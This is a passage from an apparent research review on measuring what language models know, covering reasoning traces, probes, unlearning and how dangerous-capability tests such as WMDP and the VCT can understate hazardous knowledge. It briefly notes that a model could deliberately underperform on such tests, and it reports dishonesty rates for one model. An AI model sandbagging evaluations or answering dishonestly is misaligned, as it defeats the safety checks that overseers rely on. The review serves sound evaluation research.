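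To see whether models memorise such statements, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models on TriviaQA and on questions about a set of stories and articles. False statements were common, appearing in 25% to 55% of the sentences in the traces. The researchers turned a sample of them into multiple-choice questions and tested each model at several points in training. For a false statement $h$ that the model wrote at point $p$, they defined a memorisation score

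$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) - a(M_p,h)$$

where $T$ is the last point in training and $a(M_j,h)$ is 1 if the model at point $j$ chooses $h$ and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average rise in how often the model picks its own false statement after training has rewarded it.

Statements from rewarded traces scored 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements the models made on questions outside the training set. The difference shows that the reward caused the rise, since general changes during training would have affected both groups.

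On TriviaQA, retracted statements scored nearly the same as unretracted ones in every model. Training raises the probability of the words in the false sentence as well as those in the correction, even though a reader would see a corrected error.

The multiple-choice questions had no right answer among the options, so choosing the old falsehood doesn't mean the model would prefer it to the truth. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after the reward than before. The false statements also became more probable as free text. The effect is modest, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model may pick a statement from a list without producing it unprompted.

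Memorisation was strongest for hard questions, and GRPO's formula may explain why. If a share $s$ of the answers in a group is right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$. This is 1 when half the answers are right and almost 4 when only one in 16 is, so training reinforces a false statement in that one successful trace much more strongly. Hard questions were also the most useful for training in *Beyond Reasoning*. Training only on questions with no right answer in 128 samples, about 18% of the data, produced 83% of the full gain. Training on direct answers does not reinforce false intermediate statements, because the model writes no trace.

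Rewarding correct facts in the trace, as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, could reduce the problem, but Atmakuru and Goyal warn that punishing every false statement might also suppress useful exploration. However, a model can raise a wrong candidate as a question without stating anything false. In the Kraken trace, the model wrote a question about whether Cassidy Hammond was the diver, then answered that Hammond was the architect.

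## Deciding what a model knows

How much a model knows depends on the test. In the WikiProfile tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5, with the same weights throughout, passed all four knowledge questions for 62% of the facts without thinking and for about 84% with thinking, and it encoded about 95%.

Researchers use at least five criteria for saying that a model knows a fact:

| Criterion | Most useful for | Main weakness |
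|---|---|---|
| It answers directly | Predicting what a quick reply will contain | Misses facts that need thinking or another wording |
| It answers after thinking | Finding what the model can produce without outside help | Can't separate recall from inference |
| It answers under every wording | Deciding whether a user can rely on the fact | One awkward question can fail a model that has the fact |
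| It recognises the answer | Detecting weakly stored facts | The options act as cues and allow elimination |
| Its internal states rank the answer above wrong ones | Finding information that doesn't reach the output | Requires access to the weights, and usually a trained classifier |

A strict criterion is safer for claiming that a model knows a fact, but a lenient one is safer for claiming that it doesn't, because showing that a fact is absent requires looking for it under the most favourable conditions.

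### Definitions from philosophy

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model:

- True belief: the model is confident in a true statement, accepts everything that follows from it, and accepts nothing that contradicts it.
- Justified true belief: the model is confident in a true statement and has a justification, such as sound reasoning steps or a source in its training data.
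- Intellectual virtue: the model arrives at a true belief because it aims at the truth, and not by accident.
- Useful prediction: the belief leads to mostly correct conclusions about relevant matters.
- Knowledge as a basic concept: knowledge can't be broken down into belief and justification. For a model, this might mean that the statement is in some internal store of known facts.

A model can meet one definition of knowledge and fail another. Llama-3-8B output that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It meets the prediction definition, because the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is right for almost every mammal. It also gave a correct step-by-step explanation of why platypuses are mammals, which Fierro and colleagues accept as a justification.

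Most tests of language models check whether the answer is right, but not what follows from it. None of the five definitions requires an immediate answer. We say that a person knows a name even if it takes them a minute to remember it, and by the same standard, a fact that a model recalls after thinking can count as known. Whether to test a model with or without thinking therefore depends on what the result is for.

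Experts disagree about whether the word "know" applies to models. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current language models don't know anything and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said that they don't and 34% said that they do. Given this disagreement, saying which test a model passed is more informative than saying that it knows a fact.

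### Knowledge as ranking

An earlier study led by Gekhman turned the last criterion in the table into a measure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argued that a single answer is poor evidence because it depends on the wording of the question and on how the system picks tokens. They looked instead at how a model scores all the plausible answers. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and let $S$ be a method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

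$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, which the researchers call full knowledge.

External scores use only the model's probabilities for its output tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to check it. For an internal score, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that uses the model's vectors after it has processed a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is right. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher $K$ than any external score.

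One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B scored six candidate answers as follows:

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
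| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The full study covered about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Among the external scores, asking the model to check an answer always worked best, so these models can verify some answers they rarely generate.

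On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% when the count included only questions where no sample was right in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

This knowledge is hard to use. The models' most probable answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the samples raised this to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for a majority vote. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

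The 40% applies only to the scores the researchers tried. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but they tested only three, with one wording per question. They also told the models to reply with only the answer, so the study doesn't show whether thinking before answering would have brought out the same facts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may often consist of encoded facts that direct questions miss but the right prompt or context could bring out.

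### Whether the probe adds the knowledge

A probe learns from labeled examples, and the external scores do not, so the probe might contribute information that the model lacks. *Inside-Out* guards against this by requiring that no scoring method be fitted to the facts it is used to test. The researchers removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, where someone can be the subject of one question and the answer to another, they also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, and not just easy questions from hard ones.

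The probe is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because a linear classifier trained on other people's marriages can't contain the name of the spouse of someone outside the training data. But it could have learned what right answers usually look like. In the training data, each right answer was the model's most probable answer and matched the reference text exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which produces stranger text. The probe might therefore give higher scores to tidy, typical names.

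Later work makes this a serious possibility. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that when models generate their own answers, a classifier using ten visible features of their text did at least as well as probes. Running such a classifier on the *Inside-Out* answers would show how much of the gap comes from their appearance. Appearance probably doesn't explain the Volvo case, because nothing about the text of "Volvo Buses" makes it look more correct than "BMW Group", though the word "Volvo" in the question could have helped.

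Villuri and colleagues also studied a case where the answer's text contained no clues to whether it was correct. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked them correctly 89% of the time, so the output scores already contained much of the information the probe found. The model's threshold for answering "yes" was too low, and correcting it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the output scores almost disappeared.

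A misplaced threshold can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the logic experiment shows that a model's outputs can contain much more information than its answers, so researchers should extract all the information they can from the outputs before calling knowledge hidden.

Other studies disagree about how well probes work beyond the data they learned from. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced an earlier probe that classified simple true and false statements with about 83% accuracy in Llama 2, but found that such probes work poorly on answers the model writes itself. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that probes using only 50 labeled examples picked the right answers on two multiple-choice exams up to 32 percentage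 points more often than output probabilities did. What the probes learned from science questions didn't transfer to questions about common misconceptions. The paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its conclusion may have changed.

There is fairly good evidence that a model's internal states carry some information about right answers that its stated answers don't, but how much is uncertain. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model can use it.

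### Three hard cases

Suppose a model never learned where Oasis played their first gig but infers from other facts that it was the Boardwalk. It might give this answer every time, however the question is worded, and also pick it from a list. It would then pass every behavioural test in the table, and a probe might rank the answer first too. The inference is almost as good as a memory for a user, but someone using these tests to find out what the weights store would wrongly conclude that they store the venue.

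Fierro and colleagues describe catching such guesses by removing a critical part of the question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. This catches guesses based on the type of question, but not those based on the name it asks about. Choosing facts that are hard to infer also helps. Chaudhry and colleagues found that thinking is much less useful when no chain of learned facts leads to the answer, so a right answer about someone's record label is better evidence of recall than one about their native language.

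An answer that appears once in 100 samples is harder to classify. The model counts as knowing it if one success is enough, but not if the standard requires reliability. The underlying success rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. Asking the same question about other subjects can help. If a model answers "1987" once in 100 attempts whichever band the question names, its one right answer is no evidence that it knows when a particular band formed.

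Another check is whether the model recognises the right answer once it has produced it. One success in 100 is much stronger evidence of knowledge if the model also ranks that answer first. In *Inside-Out*, at least one sample was right for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe's first choice was right for only 23.7%. The researchers suggest that the model may have guessed some of the correct answers that the probe did not choose.

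A model that recalls a fact only after a cue, such as the first letter of the answer, is most accurately described as encoding the fact but not recalling it unaided. Because cues also make guessing easier, the evaluator needs to control for guessing. One way is to give the same kind of cue for facts the model can't have learned, such as events after its training ended, and subtract the success rate on those from the success rate on the facts being tested.

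The control questions must include those that the model happens to get right. *LUMOS* (2026) built a set of questions about recent events and kept mainly those that the models failed, to avoid facts they might already have learned. The paper acknowledges that this biases the set. In a test of guessing, the same filter would remove correct guesses, which the evaluator needs to count.

Unlike an evaluator's cue, a model's thinking adds no outside information, so a right answer reached by thinking is the model's own, whether recalled or inferred.

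### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular information from a model while leaving the rest intact. Data filtering removes the information from the training text, so the model never learns it. Both lead to claims that a model doesn't know something, and these claims need lenient tests. For models that think, *REDaCT* (2026) defines the goal of unlearning as preventing a model from revealing the information in its reasoning traces or reconstructing it there.

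Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, tested unlearning on harmless invented facts. They taught an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model the biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions on each, then used several methods to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the material. They compared the answers it gave after full thinking, after an empty thinking trace, and after a trace containing only one short fixed phrase.

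After unlearning, the model often seemed to have forgotten more with thinking than without it. One method trained it to write "I don't know" in both the trace and the answer. After four rounds, forgetting looked complete when the model used thinking, but its answers still overlapped heavily with the correct ones when it used little or none. This reverses the usual effect of thinking on recall. A likely reason is that the unlearning examples all included traces, so the training mainly changed what the model did after it began to think.

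Unlearning can also remove facts from a model's final answer but leave them in its trace. Another method in *R-TOFU* replaced only the final answer with "I don't know". When the researchers removed 1% of the data, the answers scored 0.92 and the traces 0.08 on a scale where 1 means complete forgetting. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) likewise found relevant information in the traces of models whose final answers suggested that unlearning had succeeded.

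Word overlap needs a baseline too. Before the model had learned anything about the invented authors, its answers already scored 0.40 for overlap with the right ones, and afterwards they scored 0.74. Only overlap well above 0.40 suggests that the model remembers something. The study also tested only one model, on facts the model had learned shortly before, which may be easier or harder to remove than facts from its original training.

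The criteria can even give opposite results. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) looked at eight problems that a model solved before unlearning and failed afterwards. In all eight, the worked solution had become less probable, but the final answer had not. The model had therefore forgotten if we judge by the answers it gave, but not if we judge by the probability of the right answer. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds that failing simple questions doesn't show that unlearning worked, because questions that combine several facts often draw out knowledge that simple ones don't.

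A model may also rediscover what it has forgotten. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn 20 textbook algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. On average, the models then revealed nothing about the algorithm in at least 90% of test questions. The researchers then gave them programming problems that required the algorithm, allowing several attempts and giving feedback after each failure.

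Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 30.1% of these problems, while the non-thinking version solved 6.6%. Part of this difference reflects programming skill, since the thinking version also did better when both were given step-by-step instructions (72.5% against 46.6%). But that ratio is much smaller, so thinking seems to have helped in finding the algorithm as well as in writing the code. The experiment can't show whether the models reinvented the algorithms or recalled what unlearning had left behind, but either would count against a claim that the model can no longer use an algorithm.

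A recall failure can easily look like missing knowledge. When the researchers prevented models that had unlearned nothing from writing an algorithm's name, the models' success rate fell by 19% to 39%, though their weights were unchanged.

Filtering offers a cleaner comparison because researchers can train one model on filtered text and another on the full text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) both do this. Rathi and Radford removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and its free-response answers to health questions were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

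The agreement between the model's recognition and free-answer results is good evidence that it had learned little medicine. A larger filtered model might still infer some medical facts by thinking before it answers, particularly because the researchers deliberately kept biology in the training data.

Multiple-choice scores can mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) removed the text that supported particular facts and retrained small models. The filtered models lost few facts and even gained some. For example, a model that has never seen Warsaw described as a capital is less likely to choose it for the Czech Republic, so Prague can score higher. The filtered model then appears to know a fact that the unfiltered model doesn't, although it has learned nothing new about Prague.

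### What "I don't know" is worth

When a model outputs "I don't know", it may never have learned the fact, failed to recall it, or found an answer but withheld it because its confidence was too low. The *R-TOFU* results add another possibility, that training taught the model to give this response whether or not it can recall the fact.

Tests by Zhao, Hooi and Ng give a lower limit on how often thinking finds an answer that a model declined to give. On FRAMES, their set of multi-step questions, GPT-5 left 75% unanswered with thinking off, and thinking raised its accuracy by 50.3 points. At most 25 of those points can come from questions it had attempted, so at least 25 must come from questions it had declined. With thinking on, GPT-5 must therefore have correctly answered at least a third of the questions it had declined.

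Their SimpleQA results don't allow the same calculation. GPT-5 attempted 45% of those questions directly and got 41% right after thinking, so every right answer could have come from a question it had already attempted. A fair measure of an "I don't know" would count how many of the declined questions the model gets right after thinking and how many it gets wrong. The wrong answers matter because longer thinking often turns a refusal into an error.

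A model's stated confidence is also unreliable. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to give a confidence score from 1 to 100 after thinking. On SimpleQA Verified, the model got 6.6% of the questions right, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 66 points on average. A probe that read the model's internal state just before the answer was off by 7.5 points. The researchers cite evidence that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will commit to an answer than of whether the answer is right. Training can improve these reports. After the model was trained to state the probe's estimates, its average error on unfamiliar question sets fell from 54 to 11 points.

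Scoring rules also determine how much a refusal counts. Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out of a question's grade, so a model that answers correctly once and says "I don't know" seven times gets a perfect grade. Refusals were rare in their data, but this rule would make the knowledge of a model that often refuses look much more reliable than it is.

### What to report

A careful report of a model's knowledge should state:

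- whether thinking was on, how much the model could write, and whether its replies contained reasoning when thinking was off
- the wording and direction of the questions, and any passage, options or other cue
- the number of samples, the sampling settings, and the share of right answers to each question
- how the scoring treats refusals
- how often the model gets comparable facts right when it can't have learned them
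- for a probe, what it was trained on and which output-based scores it beat
- for unlearning or filtering, results with thinking on and off, what the traces contain, and how a model that never saw the material does on the same test.

With thinking allowed, GPT-5 answered all four questions correctly more often than not for about 84% of 2,150 Wikipedia facts, with eight samples per question and refusals excluded. The other 16% should be described as facts it did not reliably recall in this test, not as facts it doesn't know. GPT-5 supplied the missing fact for about three quarters of that 16% when it had the original passage.

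## How test settings can understate dangerous knowledge

Mistaking a recall failure for missing knowledge matters most when a developer uses a test to decide whether a model needs safeguards. A dangerous-capability evaluation estimates how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. If the model scores below a chosen level, the developer may release it without extra safeguards. A score that is too low can therefore put a dangerous model into public use, and the developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The opposite error leads to needless safeguards, which cost money and block some legitimate users.

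How convincing a low score has to be depends on these costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is above the level, $C$ the cost of needless safeguards and $L$ the cost of leaving out necessary ones. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when $pL > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $L$ is nine times $C$, a 10% chance that the model is above the level is enough. Anthropic was similarly cautious with Claude Opus 4. It released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give the level of help the company was worried about (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

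Elicitation covers the prompts, settings, tools and training that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the goal of elicitation as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable effort. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that brings out less than it can do.

### How the tests score knowledge

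*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a public test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the most sensitive parts. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio offers harder tests of laboratory knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the versions in use in 2026.

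| Test | Questions | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 4,157 in the original | Choose one of four options |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 107 without images | Select every correct statement out of four to ten, and no wrong ones |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 100 | Select every correct statement and no wrong ones |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 200 | Select every correct statement out of four to ten, and no wrong ones |
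| World-Class Biology | 96 | Write an answer, which three other models grade against an expert's criteria |

WMDP includes cybersecurity questions, but most other cybersecurity tests give the model a practical task, such as breaking into a practice system, and count its successes.

The format determines how much a recall failure affects the score. If a model recalls the answers to a share $r$ of the WMDP questions and guesses the rest, it scores $r + (1-r)/4$ on average, so a 10-point gain in recall raises its score by only 7.5 points. On a VCT question with seven statements, a model that judges each one correctly with probability $s$ gets the whole question right with probability $s^7$, if its errors are independent. Raising $s$ from 90% to 95% would then raise the chance of a correct answer from 48% to 70%. Errors on the same question are rarely independent, so the real difference is probably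 smaller, but a modest gain in recall could still change a VCT score considerably.

Strong models now do very well on WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 91% on the biology questions, compared with 61% for people, and 54% on the VCT, compared with 22% for people. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models quickly came to score close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice tests in this area, though the VCT was an exception at the time.

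### From recall failures to low scores

The case for under-elicitation is a short argument:

1. Tests of hazardous knowledge partly measure recall.
2. Models recall more when they think before answering.
3. Some tests or settings allow little or no thinking.
4. A low score may therefore reflect the setting, even if the model has the knowledge.

There is good evidence that the tests depend partly on recall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes biology questions that often rely on rare knowledge, and rare facts are the ones models most often store but fail to recall. But the questions also require the model to infer results and understand how biological systems interact, so thinking could raise scores by improving those inferences without changing recall. Either improvement would matter equally to a developer worried about a misleadingly low score.

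The evidence that thinking improves recall comes from the trivia experiments, where thinking raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy by 7 percentage points on one set of questions and 11 on another.

WMDP's original scoring method is the clearest case of a test that allows no thinking. Li and colleagues gave the model a question and took as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it rated most probable as the next token, so the model could not write anything first. They argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. That inference was reasonable for the chat models they tested, which had not been trained to think, but it is much less safe for a model that has learned to recall facts by thinking.

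Developers' own recent tests mostly allow thinking. Reflection AI ran each of 13 open models at its highest reasoning effort, with up to about 65,000 tokens per reply. SecureBio tested a pre-release model at the "xhigh" thinking setting. The argument that test settings understate dangerous knowledge therefore applies less to these developers than to outside researchers who reuse the original WMDP method and anyone who tests a model in a fast or cheap mode.

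Readers often can't tell which settings a developer used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports and found that none did well at listing elicitation conditions in detail. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without these conditions describes only one test configuration.

Small technical problems can also lower a score. In Reflection AI's tests, the prompt gave the answer format as "ANSWER: $LETTERS". Some models copied the dollar sign, so the scoring software treated their answers as missing. The researchers removed the sign before scoring.

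### Scores with and without thinking

Direct evidence is scarce because it requires giving the same model the same hazardous-knowledge test with reasoning on and off. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) comes close, since it reports the model's honesty in both modes. The model gave dishonest answers in 47% of cases with reasoning and 63% without. But the card reports its scores on two hazardous-knowledge tests, VCT (54.5%) and WMDP biology (85.2%), only with reasoning on.

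Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) allows a looser comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Meta ran at high reasoning effort, and two models without a reasoning setting. All three had the same limit on output length.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 40.7% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| HPCT | 48.1% | 39.4% | 33.2% |
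| MBCT | 47.4% | 41.8% | 38.5% |
| WMDP, biology | 86.3% | 86.4% | 83.2% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 73.3% | 76.5% | 65.9% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 61.4% | 70.5% | 69.0% |

The reasoning model led on all three tests that require selecting every correct statement, but it had no consistent advantage on WMDP. We would expect this pattern if thinking helps the model check statements one by one, and if WMDP's four options already give it most of the help it needs. Size is unlikely to explain the lead, since gpt-oss-120b has a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3-Coder. But the table is only weak evidence about thinking, because the models also differ in training data and the margins of error on the first three tests are 6 to 9 points each way.

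Meta's own model, however, appeared to score higher on the written biology and chemistry tests without its default prompt, which included an instruction to always reason before responding, so Meta dropped the prompt for those tests. This isn't a clean comparison either, because a model may still reason without that instruction.

More reasoning may not help much on WMDP. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) found that a biology agent was most accurate on WMDP when it took a small or moderate number of reasoning steps. The agent may have taken more steps on harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra steps made it less accurate.

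These results make it plausible that a VCT score without thinking would be too low, but they don't show by how much. Running one hybrid model on WMDP and the VCT with and without thinking, using the same scoring, would measure the difference directly.

### Refusals and recall failures

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has learned the fact, and a user who gets around the safeguards may still obtain it. Yet Reflection AI's scoring of the VCT, HPCT and MBCT counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The researchers counted refusals separately only on World-Class Biology. Beam, the company's own model, refused 4.9% of the time there, and leaving out the refusals raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8%.

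Some refusals are hard to spot. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b sometimes responded to practical hacking challenges with general advice instead of attempting them. Meta called these responses possible "soft refusals" and thought they might help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges.

Thinking changes how often models refuse, so evaluators can't attribute a gap between scores with thinking on and off to recall alone. *SafeRBench* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on harmful requests in both modes. With thinking on, medium-sized models refused more often, while the largest model gave riskier answers. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by testing a version without safeguards, as xAI did for Grok 4 Fast, and by reporting refusals separately.

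A model could also underperform deliberately, which would look like missing knowledge but need different methods to detect.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

An invented example shows how much the settings can matter. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model that scores at least 50% on a test of 100 open questions. The model under test gets the questions right with these probabilities:

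| Number of questions | Direct answer | After thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 70% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The developer can score one answer per question, take the most common of 15 answers, or count a question as passed if any of the 15 is right. For simplicity, assume that all the wrong answers to a question are the same, so that the right answer needs at least eight of the 15 votes. The expected scores are:

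| Scoring method | Direct answer | After thinking |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40% | 55% |
| Most common of 15 | 32% | 59% |
| At least one right in 15 | 71% | 79% |

The model falls below the threshold in two of the six cases and above it in the other four, although its weights never change. Voting favours whichever answer appears more than half the time. On the second group of questions, that answer is wrong when the model answers directly and right when it thinks first, so voting lowers the score for direct answers and raises it after thinking.

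Developers use different scoring methods. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes one set of evaluations that used a consensus of 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions but the best of 12 attempts for hacking challenges. Meta used the best of ten attempts for hacking and average accuracy for biology. The scoring method can also change how models rank. On one of SecureBio's practical DNA-design tasks, Beam ranked eleventh of 13 models by average score (27.9%) but fifth by its best of three attempts (51.6%).

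Changing the test settings will affect the outcome only for a model near the threshold, and a short test may not be precise enough to show whether a model is near it. On a 107-question test, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points each way, similar to the gain from thinking in the trivia experiments.

### What many answers are worth to a user

The bottom row of the results, pass@15, overstates what most users would get. In the example, the model gets each of 20 questions right 20% of the time after thinking. For each of these questions, the chance that at least one of 15 answers is right is 96%. But a user who can't tell which answer is right and picks one at random is still right only 20% of the time. Taking the most common answer lowers the success rate to 0.4%.

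Pass@15 would be almost meaningless on WMDP, because a model guessing at random among the four options would pick the right one at least once in 15 tries 99% of the time.

Pass@k is a better guide when a user can easily check each attempt. Meta gives this reason for using it on hacking challenges, where an attempt either works or fails and an attacker can try again. But checking a claim about a laboratory method may require an experiment that takes days and needs skill to interpret.

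People are also poor at judging the answers they get from models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked people with little biology experience difficult questions and gave them either several language models or only the internet. When participants with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Participants with models scored 25.3% on the MBCT, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. A novice using a model can therefore score lower than even the model's single-answer accuracy.

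A high pass@k on open questions that are hard to guess still shows that the model can produce the facts, so it would be wrong to conclude that the knowledge is absent. A more expert user, or one with a good way of checking answers, might be able to use those facts.

### Whether the trivia findings carry over

The main experiments on recall asked about spouses, authors and award dates, and recall of laboratory knowledge may work differently. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning medical codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking did not raise their accuracy and often lowered it. In some cases it also produced more invalid codes, so formatting may explain part of the result. The researchers ran the thinking mode on only 10% of the test data. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on medical codes,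 which suggests that thinking can help, but the two models were trained separately. It is therefore uncertain whether thinking helps with specialised facts as much as it helps with trivia.

Thinking could help more with hazardous knowledge than with common facts, because much hazardous knowledge is rare and Gemini 3 Pro gained more from thinking on rare Wikipedia facts than on popular ones. But thinking can't recover what a model never learned, and a model may not have learned some of this material, either because it is rare or because developers filtered it out of the training data.

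Stronger models may also have less to gain. Gekhman and colleagues found that their relative gains were smaller, and a model that already scores 91% on WMDP can gain at most nine points. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48% and 61% on the HPCT, where SecureBio's reference score for human experts is 31%. If a developer set the threshold at expert level, all 13 would still score above it after losing ten points to poor settings. Under-elicitation is a bigger concern for smaller models, models with filtered training data, and new tests on which even strong models score near the threshold.

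Test settings also matter when a developer judges a new model by comparing it with existing ones, as Reflection AI and Meta both did. The comparison may still be fair if poor settings lower every model's score equally, but if they lower only the new model's score, it will look safer than it is.

A user with a search engine may not need the model to recall facts. With browsing, o3 answered about 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* report. Hazardous laboratory knowledge seems harder to look up. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the VCT, compared with 27.7% for novices who also had language models and 22.2% for experts without them. The models helped in ways that searching did not, though perhaps through explanation or reasoning as much as recalled facts. One of the tools available to participants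 could also search the web.

Multiple-choice questions also weaken the argument because they mainly test recognition. Models often recognise facts they can't produce, so testing them without letting them think first may lower their WMDP scores only a little. For the same reason, a WMDP score may overstate what a model would tell a user who asks an open question. The VCT also lets models recognise statements, but its strict scoring allows fewer mistakes.

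Practical skill may matter more than any of these scores. Reflection AI gave 20 people without science degrees five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. Both models had scored over 50% on the VCT, more than twice the expert average. Still, 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and the company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. However, one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The trial had ten people per model and didn't test the plans in a laboratory, so it can't show how often such a result would occur.

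## What evaluators and rules ask of elicitation

A developer that gets a low score on a dangerous-capability test can always try another prompt or a larger thinking budget, so rules for these tests have to set some standard of effort. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets one. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

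### What the code and the company frameworks require

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Appendix 3.2 of the code requires developers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The examples given are adapting test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering), rate limits, scaffolding (software that runs the model through a task), tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

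These examples cover nearly everything the recall experiments varied. Longer thinking and repeated sampling are test-time compute, rewording a prompt is prompt engineering, and rewarding a model for correct recall is fine-tuning. But the examples are not a full list of what is required, and "state of the art" may mean what good evaluators already do. The requirement might not cover a method that works in recall research but no evaluator has adopted.

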